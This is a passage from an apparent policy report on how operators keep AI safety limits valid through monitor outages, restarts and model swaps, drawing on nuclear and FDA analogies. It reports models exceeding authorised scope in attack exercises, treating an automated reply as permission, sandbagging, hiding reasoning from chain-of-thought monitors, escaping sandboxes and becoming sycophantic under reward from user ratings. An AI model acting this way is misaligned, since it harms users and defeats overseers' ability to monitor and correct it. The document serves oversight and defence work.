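| Staff repair the monitor in time | The engineer on duty | A known cause and a passed test with planted attempts |
| The repair is late and the service falls back | A named manager outside the product team | The same, plus an audit of the unmonitored sessions |
| The service crosses its safety limit | A body that doesn't depend on the product's revenue | All of the above, plus a replay of the incident and tests by outsiders |

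Current practice often leaves the decision to restart to the user. When the monitor pauses an OpenAI employee's long session, the employee can examine it and let the model continue. The employee knows best what the task was meant to do, but also wants it finished. This arrangement is sensible for frequent, minor false alarms but would be a poor one for a suspected breach of a critical boundary, for which OpenAI brings in its safety and security teams.

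For larger decisions under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a deployment needs. Company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee can delay a release until its concerns are resolved. The same bodies could authorise restarts, though only the board committee has some independence from the managers who want the product back in service.

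The Fable 5 restart was closer to the nuclear pattern, because the government lifted the order after its own researchers had tested the safeguards. But the order hadn't detailed the security concern, so Anthropic had no published standard to meet. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each method of bypassing safeguards by four measures: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. If developers and governments agreed on the scores that require a suspension, they could also agree in advance on the conditions for lifting it.

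A quiet period after restart is not strong evidence that the system is safe. The coding agent's safety argument allows one harmful action in 500,000 sessions. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, the operator would need about 1.5 million sessions without a harmful action, which would take 150 days at full traffic and about four years at a tenth of it. OpenAI's several weeks of limited use without serious circumvention are limited evidence for the same reason, although OpenAI's monitoring could also reveal smaller problems.

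A gradual restart is still worthwhile because it limits the damage if the repair has failed. Suppose the coding agent returns at 1,000 sessions a day, and the monitor passed its tests but stops nothing. In one day, about 0.019 more harmful actions would get through than with a working monitor, just inside the risk budget of 0.02 for one outage. The operator can use that day to run a larger set of planted attempts on the live system, and can also restore permissions in stages, starting with read-only tools. Dai and colleagues would expand an agent's autonomy only when each assurance requirement has a measurable signal, a response specified in advance and a person responsible for escalation. That would be a reasonable test at every stage.

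After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each workload separately before letting it resume. It restarted its largest frontier training run on 28 August, after smaller runs under stricter controls. In September, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again.

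Before the next restart, on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found. Such attacks give better evidence than replays of past incidents because they can reveal routes nobody has thought of. However, OpenAI itself ran the tests, made the repairs and decided to resume.

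Outside reviewers can supply some of the missing independence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, in a separate pilot review, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A restart rule could require reviewers to repeat their attacks on the repaired system before it returns to full operation.

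## What an abrupt update does to existing limits

An operator sets its monitoring intervals, completion times and trip settings from evidence about one deployed configuration. If the developer replaces the model overnight, the documented values stay the same, but the evidence for them is about the previous model.

Carlucci and colleagues describe a "model swap discontinuity" at a generic developer, where an upgrade changes the coding agent's behaviour at once while the monitoring still matches the previous model. Help Net Security notes that the monitor keeps applying rules based on the old model's behaviour until someone rewrites them. Human reviewers may lag too, because they will probably keep looking where the old model tended to go wrong. The researchers expect this gap when staff get a new model before pre-deployment testing is complete, or before anyone has built monitors suited to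 it.

Gradual drift, such as the slow build-up of permission exceptions described earlier, shrinks the margin over months because the same pressures cause many small changes. An operator can detect it by comparing this month's exceptions and review backlog with last year's. The records show no such trend before an abrupt update, because nothing changes until the update happens.

Carlucci and colleagues derived both patterns from public documents and observed neither, although their method is meant for analysts who can watch the work being done. The mechanism is plausible, but other evidence is needed to establish whether successive models differ enough for it to matter.

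### The coding agent after a swap

Suppose the developer replaces the model behind the hypothetical coding-agent service, and the new model attempts serious harm ten times as often, in 1 of every 5,000 sessions. In a worse case, the monitor also stops only half the attempts, because they don't resemble the old model's. All figures are assumptions.

| | Old model | Ten times the attempts | Ten times the attempts, half stopped |
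|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts a day | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attempts stopped a day | 0.19 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Harmful actions that get through | 1 every 100 days | 1 every 10 days | 1 a day |
| Compared with the most the safety argument allows | Half | 5 times | 50 times |
| Monitor outage that uses up the risk budget | 2.5 hours | 15 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Average time until three stopped attempts in a day suspend the agent | 1,000 days | 3 days | 12 days |

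With ten times as many attempts, the risk budget lasts only about 15 minutes when the monitor is down. The operator's document still allows 2.5 hours, so staff could meet that deadline and still use ten times the budget.

In the worse case, which is harder to notice, unstopped harm rises to 100 times the assumed rate while the monitor runs normally and covers every session. The monitor also passes its tests if staff modelled the planted attempts on the old model's behaviour, and running those tests more often would give the same score. The service has crossed its safety limit, but the operator learns of harmful actions the monitor missed only when a customer complains or an audit finds them.

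Recalculating the completion time wouldn't reveal the problem either. The formula allows 29 minutes when the monitor is weaker and only 15 when it still stops 95% of attempts, because losing a weak monitor adds less risk than losing a good one.

The best sign available is the number of attempts the monitor stops, which rises from about one every five days to one a day. If the operator relied on the trip setting alone, about 12 harmful actions would get through before the suspension. Someone watching the weekly count would probably react sooner. But if the monitor stopped only 9.5% of the new model's attempts, it would still stop 0.19 a day, so the count would not rise, and 1.81 a day would get through.

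### How much successive models differ

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, compared GPT-6 Astra with two earlier OpenAI models in simulated security exercises before Astra's release. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. If the coding agent's attempts rose 4.6-fold, as the rate of completed attacks did from Sol to Astra, the permitted monitor outage would fall from 2.5 hours to about 33 minutes.

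An operator shouldn't apply the factor directly to its own service, because AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. AISI also named simulation awareness as the main limitation, since Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that the environment wasn't real.

Astra also asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. An operator could have left such a reply in place for months without consequences while running Sol, but after a switch to Astra the same reply would sometimes work as an authorisation.

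OpenAI's own tests point in the opposite direction. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Both sets of results can be correct because the tasks and settings differed. An operator therefore can't apply a single published ratio to its attempt rate and has to test the new model on work that resembles its own.

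The same caution applies when a customer changes supplier. In a separate incident, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. These are counts rather than rates, so they don't show how much more likely one model was to act this way in a given run.

Capability can jump between versions too. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists substantial caveats: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards,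 nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error let the models start closer to their goal than intended.

Months of experience with a sandbox that contained Sol would be little evidence that it would contain Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that AISI had expected to use the cyber exercise for several months.

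*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, reports an average success rate of 59% on long attack scenarios, up from 27% for Sol, while performance on evading detection was almost unchanged. An operator that tested the new model only on evasion would have seen no reason to revise its limits.

### A model that is harder to monitor

Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over this text than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks.

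These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI nevertheless takes the trend seriously and is still investigating it.

An operator has to consider the attempt rate and the detection rate together. If a new model made half as many harmful attempts as the old one, the detection rate of the coding agent's monitor could fall from 95% to 90% before more harm got through. At 80%, the service would reach the limit in its safety argument. So even if OpenAI is right that Astra is better aligned, switching to it could make some services less safe.

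The fall in flags is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect less misbehaviour or just less visible misbehaviour. If the flags came from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, Astra's greater control over that text could explain part of the drop.

### Updates that leave the weights alone

Changing the software or settings around the model can also make an agent more capable. AISI thinks better supporting software or a bigger budget could improve the results on its simulated network, according to Help Net Security. AISI has also shown that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

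An update could therefore make an agent more capable without changing the model's name. Better software for tracking long tasks, for example, might make the eight-hour sessions discussed earlier practical for the coding agent before the operator has tested its monitor on them.

Instructions can change just as abruptly. On 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that feeds Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation that the update unexpectedly added deprecated instructions. Grok echoed extremist posts, and the update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. According to the company's statement in Wccftech, the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Since xAI hadn't expected the update to change Grok's instructions, a rule requiring review of every deliberate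 prompt change would probably have missed it.

Earlier, in February 2025, an xAI employee added a system prompt instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that users spotted the instruction because the company let them inspect the prompt, and xAI then removed it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has given an unusually full account of an update that went wrong. The update made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

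OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to a combination of changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

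The update went through several kinds of review:

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not block the launch | They focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | People often like agreeable answers |
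| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results |

The user trial had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win approval, then judged the result by signs of approval, including the same thumbs-up ratings. The experts' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on these measures, and OpenAI overruled it.

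OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. OpenAI detected the problem about three days after the rollout began and had fully reversed the update after about five.

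A numerical limit could not have caught the fault, because OpenAI's release process did not measure sycophancy. OpenAI now says it will block launches on the basis of qualitative signals even when the numbers look good, which addresses the decision it got wrong. It has also added sycophancy tests, though these will catch only a repeat of the same fault.

If the coding agent's operator took five days to reverse the worse of the two swaps described above, about five harmful actions would get through. A small user trial would be unlikely to prevent this. A two-week trial with 100 sessions a day would have about a 75% chance of containing no harmful attempts at the new rate of 1 attempt in 5,000 sessions.

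### Detecting an unannounced update

OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle and didn't announce it proactively. Companies that build products on someone else's model therefore need their own way to notice a change. Many providers offer an endpoint (an address that customers' software sends requests to) whose name refers to a fixed version of the model. The simplest method is to log this version identifier with every response and treat any new one as an update.

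However, the identifier is only as reliable as the provider's reporting, and it may not reflect changes in the surrounding software. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical check that sends the model the letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because the provider processes requests in batches. The check therefore averages them over many requests and tests whether two sets of averages differ by more than chance would explain.

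Many providers don't reveal these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only the model's text output. They set the model to always give its most likely answer and search for prompts where two answers are almost tied, so the reply varies between them. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model gives the same answer every time.

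A short test of this kind can mislead. If two answers are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. The researchers use five prompts with three answers each, and all five prompts would produce three matching answers by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

| | Using probabilities | Using words only |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers | Up to 78% of 131 endpoints |
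| Chance of ranking a changed model above an unchanged one | About 92% | About 90% |
| Cost of hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.14 | $2.20 |
| Field trial | 189 endpoints over more than four months | 53 endpoints over 23 days |
| Suspected changes | 37 | 8 |

The accuracy figures come from models that the researchers altered deliberately, and the two studies used somewhat different sets of models. In the field trials, nobody knows how many changes the methods missed, and few of the suspected changes have an explanation. In the earlier trial, two providers said they couldn't share details and two others did not reply. In the later trial, a provider's public changelog confirmed that requests for one Mistral model were going to an entirely different model.

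Of the 37 suspected changes in the earlier trial, 34 involved models with public weights and none involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This gives OpenAI customers some reassurance about fixed versions, but only for the endpoints and months in the trial.

Even a correct alarm shows only that something changed. The cause could be new weights or new hardware, and neither test measures whether the model has become more likely to do harm. A provider could also loosen a separate safety classifier without affecting the reply to "x". A dishonest provider could recognise the test and answer it using the old model.

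Faults that affect only some requests are especially hard to find. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. If 16% of requests went to a changed model, the odds on a prompt with two equally likely answers would shift from 50–50 to at most 58–42, which is too small a change to detect from three answers.

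The checks are also slow compared with the coding agent's limits. The probability-based trial compared answers from one day to the next, but after a tenfold rise in attempts, the monitor can be down for only 15 minutes. The tests are cheap enough that they are still worth running, as long as the customer responds to an alarm by restricting the agent or repeating the planted attempts.

### Updates that reduce risk, and limits that depend less on the model

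Delaying every update until all the old tests have been repeated would sometimes do more harm than the update. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly better than Sol at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. It also found Astra less likely to lose data or make unauthorised transactions. In the GPT-4o case, the emergency prompt change and the rollback were both abrupt updates that improved matters.

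In the coding-agent example, suppose a new model would attempt harm a tenth as often as the old one. Waiting a month to test it would let through about 0.27 more harmful actions than switching immediately, whereas a single day with the worst model in the earlier table would let through one. Under these assumptions, the operator should usually test first.

If the old model is already under attack, waiting to install the update can do as much harm as running the worst model. For example, if a malicious instruction in a software library has raised the old model's attempts at harmful actions a hundredfold, about one harmful action a day gets past the working monitor. The operator should then restrict the agent's permissions while testing the update, because neither version is safe to run with full permissions.

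Some limits, such as withholding the credentials for a live database, remain more reliable when a model is replaced because they don't depend on how often a model attempts harm. After the AISI results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave advice of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists removing internet access from systems that don't need it, keeping tested backups and being able to isolate a compromised system. The centre's Peter Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was new, so organisations could have followed it before these models existed.

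How well isolation works still depends partly on the model's capability. AISI warned that sandboxes may become less reliable as models get better at escaping them. In its simulated network, a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services AISI had meant to protect. AISI had also switched off internet access for the whole exercise, so the error exposed only the simulation. An operator that switches to a more capable model can rely more on removing a connection than on filtering it, because a filter may have a flaw that the old model never found.

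## Rules for carrying limits across an update

After an update, an operator's existing limits can expire with the old version, or stay in force if the change passes a screening test. A regulator or another safety body can approve certain changes in advance, or approve a method for calculating new limits. The operator can give the new version to a few users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. An operator can combine these rules, but they lead to very different results when an update arrives without warning.

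### Limits that expire with the version

Under the strictest rule, each limit applies to one deployed configuration and expires when any part of that configuration changes. The service then runs in a fallback mode until the operator requalifies the limits.

US nuclear plants once worked in a similar way. Some of their limits depend on the physics of the fuel in the core and generally change at each refuelling. The NRC's *Removal of Cycle-Specific Parameter Limits from Technical Specifications* (1988), a letter to all reactor operators, explains that a plant generally needed a licence amendment every fuel cycle to update these limits. A plant knows its refuelling date long in advance and can apply early, but an AI operator may first learn of a new model from the version name in a response.

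The rule works well for a sudden update because nobody has to judge how important the change is. Software compares the version name with the one in the limits document and restricts the agent if they differ. However, correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt has the same effect as replacing the model. An operator that edited its prompt every week and needed two weeks to requalify would never leave the fallback mode. It would be tempted to put off useful fixes, or to stop recording small ones.

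### How much testing requalification takes

Suppose each session has the same chance p of containing a seriously harmful attempt, and sessions are independent. The chance of n sessions without an attempt is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean record can't rule out with 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If attempts do occur, the bound is higher.

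| Harmful attempts seen in n sessions | Upper bound on the rate | Sessions needed to show 1 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0/n | 150,000 |
| One | 4.7/n | 237,000 |
| Two | 6.3/n | 315,000 |

The hypothetical coding-agent service handles 10,000 sessions a day. If it sent every session to the new model, it would need 15 days to collect 150,000 clean sessions. If it sent only 1%, it would need 1,500 days, or more than four years.

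A new model exactly as safe as the old one would fail this test 95% of the time, because it would make three attempts on average in 150,000 sessions and passing requires none. The operator could instead test against a limit of 1 attempt in 25,000 sessions, the highest rate its safety argument allows if nothing else gets worse. That test requires 75,000 sessions without an attempt, and the equally safe model would pass it 22% of the time. To give that model an 80% chance of passing, the operator would have to run about 486,000 sessions, which takes seven weeks at full traffic, and accept up to 12 attempts.

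The calculation also assumes that someone would notice an attempt. If the operator relies on its monitor, a record without alarms puts an upper bound only on the attempt rate multiplied by the share of attempts the monitor detects. A model can therefore produce a long clean record if the monitor misses most of its attempts. Repeated sessions also weaken the evidence. If customers run sessions in groups of ten near-identical copies, 150,000 sessions may provide little more evidence than 15,000 independent ones.

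### Simulations, planted attempts and the old model's record

With enough computing power, an operator could simulate 150,000 sessions in a day without putting any customer at risk. It could also concentrate on dangerous situations. Suppose 1 session in 100 gives the agent access to a live database, and serious harm is possible only in those sessions. If 1,500 simulated sessions with database access produce no serious harm, the rate of serious harm in such sessions is at most 1 in 500, or 1 in 50,000 across all sessions.

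This shortcut fails if the agent can also do serious harm in the other 99 sessions. Simulations are also misleading if the model detects them and behaves differently, as Astra may have done in AISI's tests.

Planted attempts test the monitor rather than the model. After a model swap, staff should have the new model produce them, because attempts copied from the old model may be easier to catch than its own. But the monitor's score will still be too high if the new model deliberately makes its attempts easy to catch, and OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that a model could do this without being detected.

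The old model's record can shorten testing considerably if the two models are alike. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 90% chance that the new model attempts harm as rarely as the old one, and a 10% chance that it does so ten times as often. After 10,000 clean sessions, the 10% chance falls to just under 2%. If the operator had started from even odds, the chance that the new model is worse would still be 14%.

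The starting odds should come from how earlier updates turned out, but few operators have a long enough history. After three updates in a row without trouble, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of trouble at the next one is still 63%.

### Change screening

Under *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59), a nuclear plant operator may make a change without asking the NRC first if the change needs no amendment to the technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria. The criteria compare the changed plant with its safety analysis report. The table combines related criteria and adapts them to the coding agent.

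| The change needs NRC approval if it would | For the coding agent | Overnight swap to an untested model |
|---|---|---|
| Make an analysed accident more than minimally more frequent | More harmful attempts | Unknown |
| Make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely | A monitor that misses more attempts | Unknown |
| Make the consequences of an analysed accident or malfunction more than minimally worse | More damage from each harmful action | Unlikely if tools and permissions stay the same |
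| Make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result | An escape from the sandbox by a route nobody considered | Possible if the model is more capable |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | Weaker sandbox or permission rules | No |
| Depart from the method of evaluation behind the safety analysis | A new way of estimating attempt or detection rates | Only if staff also change the tests |

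The operator must write down why the change needs no approval and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. An operator whose answer is "unknown" cannot write that explanation, so a new model would normally need a full review. Moving the monitor to identical servers could probably go ahead without one.

The rule also covers tests that use equipment outside the conditions in the safety analysis. By the same logic, a trial of eight-hour coding sessions would need screening before it began.

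Screening can let many small changes through. The nuclear rule treats earlier changes as part of the safety analysis report, so the operator compares each new change with a baseline that already includes them. If the coding agent's operator regarded a 10% rise in attempts as minimal, eight such updates in a row would more than double the rate and exceed the limit in the service's safety argument.

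The EU's AI Act has a shorter test for high-risk AI systems, a category defined mainly by use. A system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The nuclear criteria, by contrast, require approval for a more than minimal increase in risk, even if the plant still complies with every other rule.

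Both tests depend on someone examining the change before making it. If a supplier has already replaced the model, the operator can only treat the change as having failed screening and fall back.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to an AI medical device when it approves the device itself. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the manufacturer submit a plan that lists the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The 2025 edition keeps these three parts. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally breaks the law.

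The plan should contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. The manufacturer sets the pass marks beforehand. If a change fails for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve, it must record the failure and leave the device as it was. It must also compare the new version with both the original device and the latest version, which would catch accumulated changes that nuclear screening can miss. The FDA also asks how manufacturers will keep test data away from the people who train the model, and what they will do if they reuse that data repeatedly.

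In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, provided it still detects nearly as many real cases as the original. If the retrained version meets these conditions, the manufacturer may release it. If the retrained version can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new submission to claim this ability, because the plan included no tests for it.

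A plan for the coding agent could permit a successor model if the monitor stopped at least 462 of 500 attempts written by that model, and if tools, permissions and the one-hour session cap stayed the same. But each new general-purpose model is likely to have abilities that no one planned for. The operator would have to block these, as the one-hour cap blocks long sessions, or send the model for full review.

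The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment.

The FDA has authorised such plans for several classes of device. But as of November 2024 it had not authorised any "adaptive" AI device, according to an FDA official quoted by Healthcare Dive. The precedent is therefore strongest for changes that a manufacturer tests before release. When a model changes overnight, those tests have not been done, and the plan does not permit the operator to continue.

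### Limits recalculated by an approved method

In its 1988 letter, the NRC offered plants an alternative to amending their licences at every refuelling. The technical specifications still require the plant to stay within its core limits, but the numerical values are listed in a separate "core operating limits report". The plant calculates new values before each fuel cycle, using NRC-approved methods named in the specifications, and may revise them mid-cycle. The values must satisfy every limit in the safety analysis. The plant sends each report to the NRC, which can follow the trend but no longer approves the values beforehand.

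For the coding agent, an approved method could set how many sessions a day may run with full permissions:

sessions allowed = h / (a × m)

Here h is the rate of harmful actions the safety argument allows, 0.02 a day. The other two terms are upper bounds from tests on the rate of harmful attempts (a) and the share of attempts the monitor misses (m). With no data on a new model, both bounds are 1, so the formula allows one session every 50 days. The service would have to fall back, just as it would if the limits had expired.

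After 3,000 clean simulated sessions, the attempt rate is at most 1 in 1,000. If the monitor misses at most 5% of attempts, the formula allows 400 sessions a day. Each additional clean session slightly lowers the bound on the attempt rate, so traffic could double about every five days and reach 10,000 sessions a day after 24 days.

Staff can repeat this calculation every hour without lowering the 95% confidence level, as long as no attempt has occurred. The bound falls below the true rate p only if the model completes 3/p sessions without an attempt, which has a 5% chance of happening however often staff recalculate. The first attempt raises the bound by more than half and cuts the permitted traffic by over a third.

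A weakness of the analogy is that no theory predicts how a new language model behaves in the way that physics predicts how a new core behaves. A new core obeys the same physics as the old one, so a method that worked last year should still work. The AI method relies only on test results, so its answer is no better than the tests.

The NRC's *Cycle-Specific Parameter Limits in Technical Specifications* describes a 1995 proposal to let nuclear plants that met certain criteria run their own analyses with less review. Staff later decided against reducing oversight because plants might misapply approved methods, and because reactor cores with mixed designs had made the analysis more complex. Dividing an AI service's requests among several models creates a similar complication, because one attempt rate can't describe all the models.

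Regulators and operators may also disagree about when a method has changed. *Risk Evaluation Approaches* (2017), an industry paper on calculated repair times, responds to an NRC proposal to require a licence amendment for changes to a plant's methods beyond set bounds. The industry wanted to list the approved approach to each hazard, such as fire or earthquakes. It argued that "method" meant the type of approach, such as whether a plant uses a probabilistic model at all.

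Before an update, an AI operator should decide which changes count as changes of method. For example, replacing the model that grades its simulated sessions should count as one, because the new grader may classify different actions as harmful.

### Staged release and automatic rollback

In a staged release, the operator sends a small share of sessions to the new version and the rest to the old one. Software increases the new version's share in steps, and returns all sessions to the old version if a warning metric crosses a set threshold. Many software companies release ordinary updates this way. The FDA asks device manufacturers whether they will have criteria or a plan for rolling back an update.

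In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike skipped the stages and sent a faulty threat-detection update to customers' Windows computers all at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate the fault affected 8.5 million machines. Many of them had to be repaired by hand. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages.

For the coding agent, a small first stage limits harm better than it detects problems. The worst model in the earlier swap example attempts harm in 1 of every 5,000 sessions and gets past the monitor half the time. At 1% of traffic, it would cause 0.01 harmful actions a day, and the old model would cause another 0.01. The combined 0.02 would be barely within what the service's safety argument allows. But the monitor would stop one of the new model's attempts only about once in 100 days.

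Suppose rollback happens at the first stopped attempt, and the monitor stops a share d of attempts. On average, the number of harmful actions that get through before the rollback is:

(1 − d) / d

If a monitor stops each harmful attempt independently with probability p, the expected number that succeed before it first stops one is (1 − p)/p. This is about 0.05 if the monitor stops 95% of attempts, 1 if it stops half, and more than 9 if it stops only 9.5%. The number doesn't depend on the size of the stages, so if the operator keeps increasing traffic until the monitor stops something, small stages delay the harm without reducing it. The operator should therefore require new evidence before each increase, such as a test of the monitor against the new model's own attempts.

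When a supplier replaces the model for everyone, the operator can introduce the change in stages only if the old version is still available under its own name.

### Keeping the safety argument up to date

All of these rules need a record of which evidence supports which limit. A "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) notes that other industries usually write safety cases before deployment and seldom revise them. It proposes a partly automated system for keeping them current, based on methods from self-driving cars. Developers attach measurable indicators to the claims in the argument, and when an indicator shows that a claim may no longer hold, the system alerts the people responsible for revising it.

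Such a record would let the coding agent's operator retire only the limits whose evidence has changed. A new model makes the measured attempt rate, the detection rate and the repair time calculated from them unreliable, but the evidence that the monitor covers every session still holds. If only the monitor changes, coverage and detection both need testing, while the model's behaviour stays the same.

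Automatic tracking, like any list of tests, misses problems that no test covers. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, so an indicator system built from its tests would have raised no alert.

In 2026, Carlucci and colleagues extended the idea beyond the model, arguing that developers should combine model tests with continuing checks on whether controls still work. They derived requirements from published safety frameworks and laws, compared each with outside evidence, and marked it as evidenced, violated or unknown. They turned each unknown into a request for disclosure. An operator could use the same labels after an update, marking a requirement "unknown" rather than treating old evidence as current merely because nothing had contradicted it.

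They also found no published process for checking how permission rules drift over time. Code review examines changes one at a time and can miss their combined effect. Revising a safety case after every update could miss it too, so the operator should sometimes compare the whole configuration with the one it first approved.

### Urgent fixes

An operator sometimes has to change a system quickly because leaving it alone is dangerous. NRC regulations once did not allow nuclear plants to depart from their licences in an emergency. The NRC's *Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications in an Emergency* (1982) proposed allowing this, and the final rule followed in 1983.

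The current version for newer reactors is in the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (10 CFR 53.740). A plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence or technical specifications if:

- there is an emergency, and the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety;
- no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent;
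- a senior operator, or at some plants a generally licensed reactor operator, approves the action first.

The approval requirement sets a minimum rank for the person who approves. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft clarification of the equivalent rule for older plants, explains that the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available, and that these staff need neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement. An AI service could similarly let the engineer on duty approve an urgent fix at night without waiting for an executive.

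When the emergency rule doesn't cover a situation, the NRC can agree not to enforce a licence condition for a specified period. It still considers enforcement over the root causes of the plant's need for the exemption. This gives operators a reason to prevent foreseeable emergencies.

The rule would apply to the coding agent in the earlier attack through a software library, in which attempts rise a hundredfold and one harmful action a day gets past the working monitor. A patch is ready, but testing it takes a day. The operator could install it immediately and check the monitor an hour later. Even if the patch failed to stop the attack and also disabled the monitor, about 0.8 harmful actions would get through in that hour, compared with one if the operator waited a day.

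On these figures, installing the patch is better than waiting with full permissions. But the operator could also make the agent read-only during the test. Because that option is permitted and safer, the nuclear rule would not allow an emergency departure from the limits.

The case for departing from these rules is stronger when falling back doesn't help. For instance, a read-only agent can still expose secrets it reads, and a customer may depend on a service that can't safely stop. The operator should then install only the fix, without any new model or features the developer has bundled with it. The operator should set a deadline, such as 24 hours, for requalifying the limits or falling back.

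### An overnight swap, hour by hour

Suppose the developer replaces the coding agent's model at 02:00 with the same worst model. The operator doesn't know how often the new model attempts harm or how many of its attempts the monitor stops. Without a rule, about one harmful action would get through in the first 24 hours.

The table shows three of the rules, each applied separately, and its timings are also assumptions. The old model is available only under staged release, which requires it.

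| Time | Limits expire | Limits recalculated | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
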